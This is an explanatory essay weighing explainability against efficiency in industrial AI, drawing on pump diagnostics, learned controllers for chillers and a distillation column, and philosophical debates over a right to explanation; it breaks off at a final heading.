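# Explainability and efficiency in industrial AI: which should come first, and what interpretable models cost

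## What do explainability and efficiency mean in industrial AI?

Industrial AI is the use of machine learning in factories, power stations, electricity grids and process plants. Engineers fit a model to past records, such as sensor readings, images and maintenance logs, instead of writing out every rule by hand. *Rethinking industrial artificial intelligence* (Lee and Su, 2025) lists predictive maintenance, decision-making and real-time control among the uses of industrial AI. Some of these models are so large that nobody can follow how an input leads to an output. Whether a plant should insist on systems whose outputs can be explained, even if that means losing some accuracy, output or money, is partly an ethical question about what workers, customers and neighbours may demand. It is also an engineering question, because the answer depends on how large those losses are.

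### Advising, deciding and controlling

At the Salem nuclear plant on the Delaware River, six large pumps per unit draw in river water to cool the steam condenser. Grass and debris foul the system, and the pumps develop faults. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory built a program called VIPER that takes in temperatures and motor current and returns a likely diagnosis. A maintenance engineer reads the diagnosis and decides what to do.

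Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, tested VIPER, which runs three models side by side, on four cases with known answers. In one case, the fault was in the diffuser, the part of a pump that slows the water and raises its pressure. A neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees with pooled outputs) both returned a diffuser fault, while a support vector model returned fouling. An engineer can open a second screen that lists the readings that most influenced each model's result. For the random forest, the top reading was a motor bearing temperature between 90.56°F and 107.91°F, a range in which past diffuser faults cluster. The majority diagnosis was correct in three of the four cases, including this one. In the fourth, only the neural network was right.

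A camera system that rejects parts has a different job, because it makes decisions within the process. A typical system photographs each casting on a belt and scores it with a neural network trained on images that inspectors have labelled good or defective. If the score passes a threshold, a gate pushes the casting into the reject bin without anyone looking at it first. An operator may still want to know the reason afterwards, since a run of rejects could mean a worn mould or a dirty lens. *Towards next-gen smart manufacturing systems* (Abhilash, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists defect detection among the common manufacturing applications of explanation methods, along with surface quality, condition monitoring and process control.

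The third job is control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller for chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning in large buildings. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to do well on a score its designers choose, here low energy use. Every five minutes, the controller took in 50 sensor values and returned 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which machines to run. It used about 9% less energy than the existing rule-based controller on a university campus, and about 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as two live field experiments rather than a broad rollout, and notes that control went back to the old rules whenever no safe action was available.

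A system can also move from advising operators to controlling equipment directly. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. According to the company's account in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article on a 2026 conference talk, a learned controller gave recommendations for the first six months, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The controller has since run the valves directly for more than four years. In this second stage the column became an autonomous industrial system, one that acts on the plant without a person approving each action. Yokogawa, which developed the controller with ENEOS, sponsored the article.

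### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow. Short rule lists and small decision trees are the usual examples. Size matters as much as type. Abhilash and colleagues point out that people can't work through a rule-based system with very many rules.

An additive model, in full a generalised additive model or GAM, gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

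g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome to predict, and E[y] is its expected value given the inputs x1 to xk. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a pump has a diffuser fault, E[y] is the probability p of a yes. The constant b0 is the starting level, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The link function g puts E[y] on a scale where adding these terms makes sense. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

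Suppose an engineer fitted such a model to pump records like Salem's. The curve for bearing temperature might count slightly against a diffuser fault below about 91°F, in favour of one from there to 108°F, and against it again above 108°F, with a peak of +2 near 100°F (the heights are invented). If b0 is −3 and every other reading contributes zero, the model puts the chance of a fault at about 5% before bearing temperature is added. A bearing at 100°F raises the sum to −1 and the chance to about 27%.

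The engineer can check that curve against what she knows about bearings, and a given reading adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other sensors show. This is also a weakness, because separate curves can't represent a case where a warm bearing matters only when motor current is also high. The modeller has to add a term for the pair.

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) quotes a 2019 definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which covers both proprietary functions and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. A plant owner may be able to get access to a proprietary model through a contract clause, but a network with millions of weights would still be unreadable.

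A black box of that size can only be given a post-hoc explanation, an account of its decision that a separate method produces after training. LIME, one such method, produces the lists of influential readings on VIPER's second screen. SHAP is another in wide use. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. For example, a heat map over a rejected casting might highlight a scratch when the network had reacted to a change in the lighting. That explanation would be unfaithful, even though an inspector would find it convincing.

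Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, since an explanation can correctly describe a model that is wrong. In the diffuser case at Salem, the neural network and the support vector model gave different diagnoses, although both had the temperature difference across the condenser as their top reading. The engineer could not have told which model was right from a list of top readings, even a fully faithful one.

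The published definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable" that Zschech and colleagues collected conflict with one another. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models constrained in form, and uses "explanation" for a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. Zachary Lipton counts post-hoc explanation as one kind of interpretability. Tim Miller treats the two words as equivalent, while for Christoph Molnar explainability requires interpretability and additional context.

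Under this disagreement, if a purchasing contract asks for an "interpretable" defect detector, a neural network with a heat map attached qualifies under Lipton's usage but not under Rudin's. Rudin's usage is safer for a plant because it distinguishes a readable model from an explanation added later. Explainability is then the broader notion, meaning that a particular person can learn the reasons for a decision from the system, together with its records and tools. An interpretable model is one way to achieve this. Logs and post-hoc methods may also achieve it, but how well they do so needs to be shown with evidence.

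### What counts as efficiency

Efficiency is what the plant gains from an AI system. It includes the system's accuracy, the plant's output and the energy and material used to produce it, and the cost of building and running the system. Improving one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the truth on data it has not seen. It can mislead when most records belong to one class. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had about 174,000 healthy records from the Salem pumps and about 46,000 that showed fouling. A model that returned "healthy" every time would be right on 79% of them but never find a fouled pump. They scored their models by recall instead, the share of true cases that a model catches.

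For the same pumps, accuracy is only loosely connected to output. If a fault takes out some pumps, the plant has to run at reduced power, and if more than half are unavailable, the unit shuts down. A missed diagnosis can therefore reduce generation a great deal or not at all, since some types of fault in the records never affected it. In the forging plant that *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes, steel is scrapped when its temperature varies too much, mainly on restart after downtime or while the furnace is only holding the rods warm. A temperature model that performs poorly on restart could save little steel, even if excellent results in steady running give it a good average score.

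The work and computing needed to build and run a system are easier to overlook. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day. They chose reinforcement learning partly so that engineers would not have to develop and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. ENEOS and Yokogawa did build a simulator of their column, and then spent months of operators' time on review. VIPER also needs extra computing, though on a smaller scale, because it runs three models. Walker and colleagues note in their 2024 report that if the neural network always beat the other two models, running it alone would take less computing. The engineer would then no longer see the disagreements between models that tell her to look more closely.

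People often use evidence about a model's accuracy to support claims about a plant's efficiency. The familiar chart in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises doesn't measure output or cost, so it can't show that a plant would produce less with a simpler model. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds the same gap in its field, where studies rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

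Reported savings also depend on the baseline. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the ENEOS controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. The chiller savings of 9% and 13% are relative to hand-written rules. Neither comparison shows how much an interpretable learned controller would have saved, which we would need to know to calculate any savings lost by choosing one. Advocates of interpretable models can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a simpler model was as cheap to build because it was equally accurate on a test set.

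### What "priority" can mean

To say that explainability should have priority over efficiency is to say one of three quite different things.

Explainability may be one weighted goal among several, to be traded against energy use at some rate. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat temperature this way in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller's score subtracts penalties for fan speed, valve opening and warm air, each multiplied by a coefficient that the designers set, so a large enough energy saving can offset a little extra heat. They reported energy savings of 14–21% and no safety violations in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, so a weighted score can be compatible with safe operation.

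Or it may mean a minimum that a system must meet before anyone maximises efficiency. The chiller controller treats its operating limits this way. At each step it samples 100,000 possible actions and discards those that it predicts will break a limit, however much energy they would save. From the rest, it normally picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.

In the strongest sense, putting explainability first means that even the smallest gain in explainability outweighs any loss of efficiency. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

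An invented example shows how the choice of model depends on the way a plant weighs explainability against efficiency. The plant can choose a neural network that saves 13% of its energy, an additive model that saves 11%, or a five-rule list that saves 6%. Its staff rate the three for explainability at 2, 7 and 9 out of ten. If each point of explainability is worth 0.3 percentage points of energy savings, the neural network is the best choice; at 0.5, the additive model is. If the plant requires a rating of at least 6, the neural network is ruled out, and the additive model is best because it saves more than the rule list. If explainability always takes priority, the plant must choose the rule list, and would have to even if the list saved no energy.

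A design requirement is a minimum that a system must meet to be built or released, and it is set before anyone chooses the model. Engineers already treat pressure limits this way. One advantage is that nobody has to decide how much efficiency a given gain in explainability is worth. Such trade-offs are hard to quantify even for temperatures. Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to get specific penalty values for breaches of their limits, and explainability has no agreed unit. Abhilash and colleagues call the lack of a standard way to evaluate explainability one of the most significant challenges in manufacturing.

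A requirement still needs a test that a system can pass or fail. For example, a shift engineer must be able to find out which region of the image led to the rejection of any given casting. The team at ENEOS applied something close to a requirement before the controller operated any valves. If the controller's behaviour was difficult to explain, or its energy benefit was unclear, the team sent it back for more training. Control Global does not report how the team decided whether behaviour was difficult to explain.

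## Why should explanation be a design requirement?

A design requirement binds engineers before they know what it will cost them, so it needs a good argument. The argument for requiring explanation has four premises:

1. Autonomous industrial systems take decisions that can injure people, stop production or change workers' duties, and nobody approves each one.
2. Those who deploy the systems must be able to answer for these decisions.
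3. They cannot answer without knowing what produced a decision.
4. They cannot reliably recover that knowledge later unless someone built the system to supply it.

If all four are true, engineers should make explainability a requirement from the start, as they do with safety. For example, they plan how to protect the operator's hands from a stamping press before they build it.

### Decisions that nobody approves

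The distillation column at Yokkaichi already runs without anyone approving each action. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) expect more plants to follow, needing fewer decisions from human experts as companies build AI into sensors, drives, control systems and production scheduling. Both work for ABB, which sells automation equipment. In one of their examples, the controller of a robot that works next to people has to tell ordinary contact from a dangerous collision and slow the arm down, without time to ask a person first.

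A lot of industrial AI does not fit this premise. VIPER only advises the maintenance engineers at Salem. The chiller controller did act alone, but within its operating limits a poor choice mostly wastes electricity. The premise is true of systems that act alone and can do serious harm, so a requirement based on it should cover only those systems.

Drawing that boundary takes some care. Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems*, point out that subsystems that each meet ethical standards may fail to meet them together, because they exchange feedback and change the conditions their developers assumed. For example, a demand forecast may seem harmless on its own, but it affects workers when a scheduler uses it to cancel a shift.

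### Answering for a decision

Someone who is accountable for a decision has to answer to other people for it, take their questions, and bear the consequences if the answer is bad. Vermesan and colleagues write that in established industrial settings, the accountable person or firm has been the machine's owner, developer, manufacturer or operator. It is harder to identify who is accountable when machines keep learning after installation. If a machine's behaviour comes from its interactions with its surroundings rather than its original programming, the manufacturer and the operator can't always predict it, and it becomes unclear who should be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004.

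Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who write on the ethics of AI, turned a similar concern into a general principle. They took four principles from medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Vermesan and colleagues apply the same five principles to industry but call the fifth explainability.

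It makes sense to ask the two questions together. A company can easily name a responsible manager, but she can't explain why the line stopped if she can't find out herself. The principle supports requiring an explanation, but it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or who must be able to follow it.

One could also hold firms to account without asking them for reasons. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its system causes whether or not anyone was at fault. A fitter injured by a robot has to show that it hit him, which he can do with a movement log or a witness. Nobody needs to know why the controller moved the arm. This would close the financial part of the responsibility gap, because the firm would owe compensation even for behaviour it couldn't have predicted. It would also give the firm a reason to prevent accidents while leaving it free to choose how.

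Strict liability is a good way to decide who pays. If a controller spoils a batch of rubber, compensation may be all the customer wants. But the fitter's colleagues have to work beside the same robot the next day, and they want to know whether the accident will happen again. Other decisions, such as a change of shift, may cause no injury that a court would compensate. The people affected want the decision reviewed, and the reviewer needs to know the reasons for it.

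### Workers managed by algorithm

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the most developed argument that people are entitled to such reasons. On the account of rights she uses, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest against a standing threat, and do so better than the alternatives. The burden it imposes must also be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

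The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's case to decision-makers, plan around their rules and get mistakes corrected. It matters most in hierarchies that people can't easily avoid. She includes private institutions whose benefits are too great to give up, and a small town's main employer is a plausible example. In Washington, D.C., the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Vredenburgh also mentions platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

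Suppose a factory's scheduling system moves a packer from days to nights because her packing rate has fallen below a threshold. On Vredenburgh's account, the employer owes her two kinds of explanation. The first is a causal explanation of what generally raises the rate, so that she can get back on days. The second is a normative explanation, which covers the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. Knowing these, she can object that her rate falls whenever the conveyor jams.

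Giving the packer her score would not be enough. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom several companies rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with a psychiatric diagnosis and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds for complaint.

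Vredenburgh limits the burden on employers by asking only for high-level rules and free access to experts who can help people use them. Union representatives already provide some of this help. She adds that British guidance on workplace discipline already calls for employers to have clear rules and record their reasons, which suggests that the burden is manageable. A complex model can still make the decisions as long as simpler rules describe them well enough. She is stricter about high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, where she would rule out an opaque procedure if it left people no chance to learn how to comply.

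Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right of this kind. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is none in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation that helps people defend themselves must track the truth, and others must be able to check it independently. They argue that meeting these conditions makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what makes a decision good and can't set the criteria in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may still require detailed explanations in particular cases.

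This objection mostly doesn't apply to the packer's case, because her employer chose the threshold in advance and can state it. It would apply more strongly to a model that had learned which workers perform well together.

The right also covers only part of what happens in a factory. Vredenburgh leaves open how far fairness requires explanations in economic life, and the interest in self-advocacy belongs to people who live under an institution's rules. That interest supports the packer's claim but does little for a visitor injured by a robot or a neighbour who breathes in a release from the plant. Their claims must rest on the more general duty to answer for harm.

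### Is a good test record enough?

A plant manager might try to answer for a system without knowing what produced any of its decisions. She could use its test record to show that it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) sets out several versions of this view before arguing against it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may trust an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy doses if the process behind it is reliable. Besides accuracy on a test, this requires that engineers have specified, coded and maintained the system well, and that experts agree its outputs are a sensible basis for the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract. Some defenders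 of opaque systems add that people can't fully explain their own decisions either.

Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final choice. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants working alone were right 55.5% of the time, while those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time. When their first answer differed from the system's, they kept their own in 72% of cases.

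So the manager can't assume that good advice leads to good decisions. But the experiment doesn't show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman thinks that current methods typically fail to get people to rely on AI the right amount. The result also has little bearing on a controller that runs its valves directly, since nobody can choose to ignore its output.

His second argument does apply to autonomous systems. When a decision goes wrong, people use the explanation to work out what to change. Suppose a robot controller failed only three times in 10,000 trials, and then its arm strikes a fitter on the night shift. If the cause was the reflective jacket that everyone on that shift wears, and nobody wore one during the trials, the failure rate from the trials is a poor guide to the risk on that shift.

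Investigators could discover this without reading the network's weights, by replaying the accident with and without the jacket and seeing whether the arm stops. So the premise is true if "what produced the decision" means the inputs and conditions that made the difference, but too strong if it means that someone must be able to follow every step of the calculation.

How much detail people need also depends on what they are asking. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing a system's high-level rules, knowing how the code carries them out, and knowing how a particular run produced its output. The packer can contest her transfer if she knows the rule, but the accident investigators need to know what happened during the run.

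In one of Vredenburgh's cases, knowing the rule was enough. An Australian government system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to the many claimants with seasonal or insecure work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

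### Can engineers add explanations later?

The strongest reason to plan for explanation in advance is that replaying an accident requires the same model and inputs, and no explanation method can recover an overwritten model. The chiller controller's networks changed daily, so an engineer who wanted to explain a setting from last March would need that day's network and sensor readings, and preferably a list of the actions the controller had ruled out.

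The engineer can't count on working it out from physics either. Tan and Hoffmann note that building a detailed physical model of every machine isn't economical, and that plants overhaul their equipment every few years without updating the engineering data. Vermesan and colleagues recommend tracking datasets, processes and decisions throughout a system's life. They also suggest a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment that represents the complete state of the system at any time.

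Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP produce explanations for models that weren't designed to be explained, so the premise is false if it means that explanation is impossible without such design. How far to trust these explanations is a separate question.

XMANAI, a European research project on manufacturing, developed an approach called X-by-Design, where X stands for "explainable". Capaccioli, Agostinho and colleagues argue in *Integrating Explainability-by-Design for Transparent and Efficient AI in Manufacturing* that engineers who leave explainability until later may have to retrain their models, which takes a lot of labour and computing. In their process, the team first asks users, through workshops and questionnaires, what they need to understand. It turns the answers into requirements, written as short statements of how and why a user interacts with the system. It then designs explanations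 of the data, the model and the results, and builds them.

The project tried this with four companies. At CNH, which makes farm and construction machinery, operators wanted to know which sensors pointed to the cause of a machine error. Few were used to statistical charts, so the team gave them a simplified plot of the components most likely to be failing. Maintenance engineers got a more detailed matrix relating types of anomaly to sensors. At Whirlpool, demand planners wanted to know what drove the sales forecasts and why some had been inaccurate.

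The team used SHAP and a similar method to explain the Whirlpool models after training them. Yet Capaccioli and colleagues recommend X-by-Design partly to reduce the need for such post-hoc explanations, which they call complex and often unreliable. They also report no measurements of money saved or decisions improved. The pilots are better evidence for asking early who needs an explanation, and of what, than for any particular type of model.

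This leaves a premise that is narrower than the original but more secure. Before a system starts work, its owner has to arrange to keep the inputs, the actions and each version of the model, and a way to rerun them. The owner also has to decide whose questions the system must help answer. None of this requires an interpretable model, although a model as simple as a five-rule list would make the job much easier.

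### A car factory that set its requirement late

One large car maker installed an AI system before anyone had considered what its users would need explained. In its factory, painted bodies wait for final assembly in a buffer of up to 27 lines, each holding up to 15 bodies. During assembly, conveyors move them from station to station on a fixed cycle. Several hard-to-assemble cars in a row can stop the whole assembly line. Experienced supervisors chose the next body by hand, helped by some rules of thumb.

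Developers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make this choice. They penalised it for breaking the supervisors' rules, more heavily for the more important ones, and rewarded it for the number of cars that a simulated assembly line produced. The network's choices gave significantly higher simulated productivity than the supervisors' past decisions. Management and the works council, which represents employees, agreed with the developers that the system would only make recommendations.

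After installation, supervisors tended to reject recommendations that differed a lot from what they would have done themselves. The system had most to offer in those cases, since a recommendation that matches the supervisor's own choice changes nothing. Tan and Hoffmann say that plant operators and technicians react more harshly, switching software off the first time it gives a false output they can't explain, but give no data for this. They also call explainable AI "an ethical necessity", citing the need to justify decisions.

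The evidence from the car factory is also thin, because the developers noticed the pattern and talked to staff but did not run a study. A lack of explanations may not have been the only cause, since supervisors could see things that the simulation left out, such as a workstation that was short-staffed that day.

Some of the developers and their colleagues then worked out in retrospect what requirement they should have had. They identified supervisors, assembly workers and managers as the groups with a stake in the recommendations, and listed what each group needed to judge whether the system was trustworthy, take responsibility and improve the process. They thought responsibility was the best explanation for the supervisors' behaviour. If the line stopped, a supervisor could defend her own judgement, but she could justify following the network only by saying that the computer had recommended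 it.

To defend the network's choice, she would have to know why it was better than the car body she had wanted. The team proposed simulating both choices in the factory's digital twin and showing her the consequences. She might learn that her choice would make a stoppage more likely, or that the recommended car was blocking others the line would need soon.

The team wrote the requirement from a template that specifies who a system must be explainable to, in what context, and which aspect must be explained. Here, supervisors had to be able to understand what made the system's recommendation better than the options they might favour at first. The template also led to a test in which researchers would give supervisors sample decisions with explanations and ask them to justify their choices. If the choices were poor, or the justifications made too little use of the explanations, the team would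 have to revise its approach.

The team did not build or test the explanations, leaving that to future work. It saw no need to replace the neural network, because the comparison would come from simulations rather than the network's internal criteria. This fits Buijsman's conclusion that people can use opaque AI even in high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He advises against systems that largely replace human decision-making, so his solution would not help a plant that wanted the network to release car bodies on its own.

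The proposed explanation would also be of limited use to an engineer investigating a stoppage. A simulation can show that one car was a better choice than another even if the network picked it for an unrelated reason. That may be all a supervisor needs to defend her decision, but an engineer has to find out what the network responded to, which would require a second explanation requirement written for engineers.

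## What is the case for putting performance first?

Supervisors at the car factory turned down recommendations that might have raised output. Someone who puts performance first would tell them to follow the network even if no one could explain its choices. The best-known defenders of this view write about medicine, where a wrong decision can kill. They think high stakes are a reason not to require explanations, because a less accurate system harms more people.

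### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods, although its mechanism remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London points out that evidence that patients do better on the drug justifies such prescriptions. He thinks an opaque diagnostic system that passes equally careful tests deserves the same trust.

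A plausible explanation can do harm. For a long time, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. The practice persisted because the theory sounded right, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, and a black box catches 94% of the cases while an interpretable model catches 90%. Choosing the interpretable model would mean missing 20 more cancers, and anyone who recommends it has to say how those 20 patients, or others, would benefit in return. Relying on the doctor's own judgement isn't safe either. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods.

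London's argument is conditional. Buijsman quotes him as arguing against putting explainability first "in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". Much of medicine fits that description, but engineers often know the physics of their equipment well.

In a well-known pneumonia study, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It did so because hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the network to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care. The mistake would be to use it for a decision that nobody had tested it on.

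A plant could make the same mistake. If a pump fouls often, engineers inspect it every week, so it rarely fails, and a model may learn to rate it as safe. A manager who cuts inspections of pumps rated low-risk would then cut them for the pumps that need them most. London's remedy is to test the effect of cutting inspections before relying on the ratings. This works if someone thinks to run the test. With an additive model, an engineer could notice that past fouling lowers the predicted risk, even if she had not suspected a problem.

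### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma, who call their view computational reliabilism, require more than a good test score. A system that uses photographs of faces to predict who is a criminal would fail their standard even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

Expert review is a useful but coarse safeguard. Experts can reject photographs of faces as evidence without examining how the model works. But photographs of castings are the right input for a defect detector, so experts would accept them and could miss that the detector responds to the lighting.

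Buijsman also distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. He thinks defenders of opaque systems need a view about fair procedures to get from the first to the second. John Rawls described a criminal trial as an imperfect procedure, which is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Even a wrong verdict is then justified if the court followed the procedure. On this view, a plant could defend a controller's bad decision by showing that the controller usually makes good ones.

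The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that "interpretability" is the right name for what people want, and she proposes other solutions to the problems it is supposed to solve. She would justify belief in an output by the system's reliability, as Durán and Jongsma do, and check for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups. For example, a works council could find out whether a scheduling system gives older packers more night shifts by counting the shifts, without examining the model.

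Krishnan's approach works less well when a person and a system disagree. She suggests it's enough to know which features the system considered. Buijsman objects that lists of important features have brought little or no improvement in experiments, and such a list could not settle the diffuser case at Salem. Krishnan's question is still worth asking when people at a plant want an "interpretable" system, because counting night shifts and investigating an accident require different tools.

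### Decisions that need no explanation

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins (2019) concludes that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks requiring all AI to be explicable is as odd as requiring it of all children.

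One of Robbins's examples is a system that flags suspicious card payments. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so a false alarm is only annoying. Another system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it detects them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds sooner. He argues that the system can't cause harm, because a caller whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he concedes that operators might come to rule out cardiac arrest whenever the system doesn't detect it. A pump monitor would create the same risk if engineers stopped checking the pumps themselves.

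For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins is stricter than the other defenders of performance. He imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asked why, saying that the surgeon is the best in the world wouldn't answer the question. For Robbins, a good record doesn't justify a particular decision, which is close to the opposite of what Durán and Jongsma claim.

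Robbins argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. Suppose a system turns down a loan application and lists its reasons. A bank employee can judge them only if she already knows which reasons are acceptable, such as a high ratio of debt to income. But if she does, the bank could write those reasons into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations.

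Robbins's argument assumes too quickly that someone who knows which considerations are acceptable also knows how much each should count. A maintenance engineer knows that bearing temperature is legitimate evidence of a diffuser fault and that the day of the week is not, but she may not know at what temperature the risk peaks. An additive model can learn this from the records and show it as a curve of risk against temperature, which she can then check. Robbins sets aside systems that are explainable by design to focus on opaque ones, so his dilemma is an objection to adding explanations to a black box, not to learning an interpretable model from data.

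The value of an explanation also depends on who needs it. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design weapons and investigate unwanted behaviour. Soldiers need to predict when a weapon will work and when it won't, which training can teach them without making them engineers. He also worries that explainability could become a formality that makes users less careful. Operators who work beside a robot similarly need to know when the arm will stop, and a reliable rule is more useful to them than an explanation of the network. If the robot breaks that rule, whoever investigates will still need the explanation.

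### Setting goals instead of asking for reasons

David Weinberger, a technology writer with long ties to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants to move the public debate away from individual decisions. He made his case in a 2018 op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, and in a longer essay. According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he argues that people build models by reducing the number of variables until they can understand the model. Machine learning can use many more variables, and simplifying a model to explain it loses that advantage.

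Weinberger proposes that society should instead decide what each kind of system is optimised for. People can debate whether a self-driving car should put speed or safety first, and how much of one it should give up for the other, without knowing anything about neural networks. Once regulators or public pressure have settled the goals, companies can build systems to meet them. In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) goes further and describes the world itself as the ultimate black box. On this view, a lack of explanation need not count as a failure.

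For a chemical plant, this could mean annual limits on injuries, emissions and unplanned shutdowns. The owner could use any controller that kept the plant within them. Like strict liability, the scheme would leave engineers free to choose the method, but it would also let the public say in advance what it wants from the plant.

The weakness of putting performance first is that regulators have to choose a measure of performance, and it may not capture what they care about. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) describes a study of which entries in medical records best predict a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no sense as causes. The model was picking out people who use a lot of health care. The researchers found this problem by looking at what the predictions depended on, and the model's accuracy at predicting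 recorded strokes would not have revealed it.

Good overall safety figures can also hide harm to particular people. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such patterns risk hot spots. Its example is a rise in deaths among schoolchildren, which the public would be unlikely to accept even if total road deaths fell. In a plant, total injuries might fall from ten a year to six while injuries to night cleaners rise from one to four. The regulator could add a separate limit for cleaners, but only after someone noticed the pattern.

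To judge a system by its performance, people outside the company need to see where its errors fall. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* criticises vendors who refuse to disclose how they validated a system or how its errors are distributed. A plant that wants to justify a system by its results instead of explaining its decisions therefore has to publish those results for each shift, product and operating condition, and say how it tested the system.

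### Do people explain themselves any better?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it would be a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, whose reasoning is also opaque. London makes a similar point about doctors, who draw on associations they may be unable to state when they decide whether a drug will suit a patient older and sicker than the people in the trial. Plants also rely on such judgement. An experienced operator may sense that a distillation column is about to flood without being able to say how he knows. If his manager trusts him because he is usually right, she seems to have the same reason to trust a controller with a better record.

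Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one difference that matters in industry. A company that installs the same controller in forty plants may install the same fault in all of them, whereas the plants' human operators will make different mistakes.

Buijsman adds that imperfect explanations can still be useful. Others can judge the reasons people give, and he thinks the practice of explaining important decisions probably arose because it improves those decisions. A manager can ask the operator what he noticed and what he would have done if the feed had been colder. His answers may be partly invented, but she can compare them with the plant's records and other operators' accounts.

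After a serious accident, investigators interview the operators and expect them to explain what they did. Holding machines to the same standard would mean requiring an explanation of the controller's decisions too, at least those involved in serious accidents.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman's main reply, that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, is meant to persuade even someone who cares only about outcomes.

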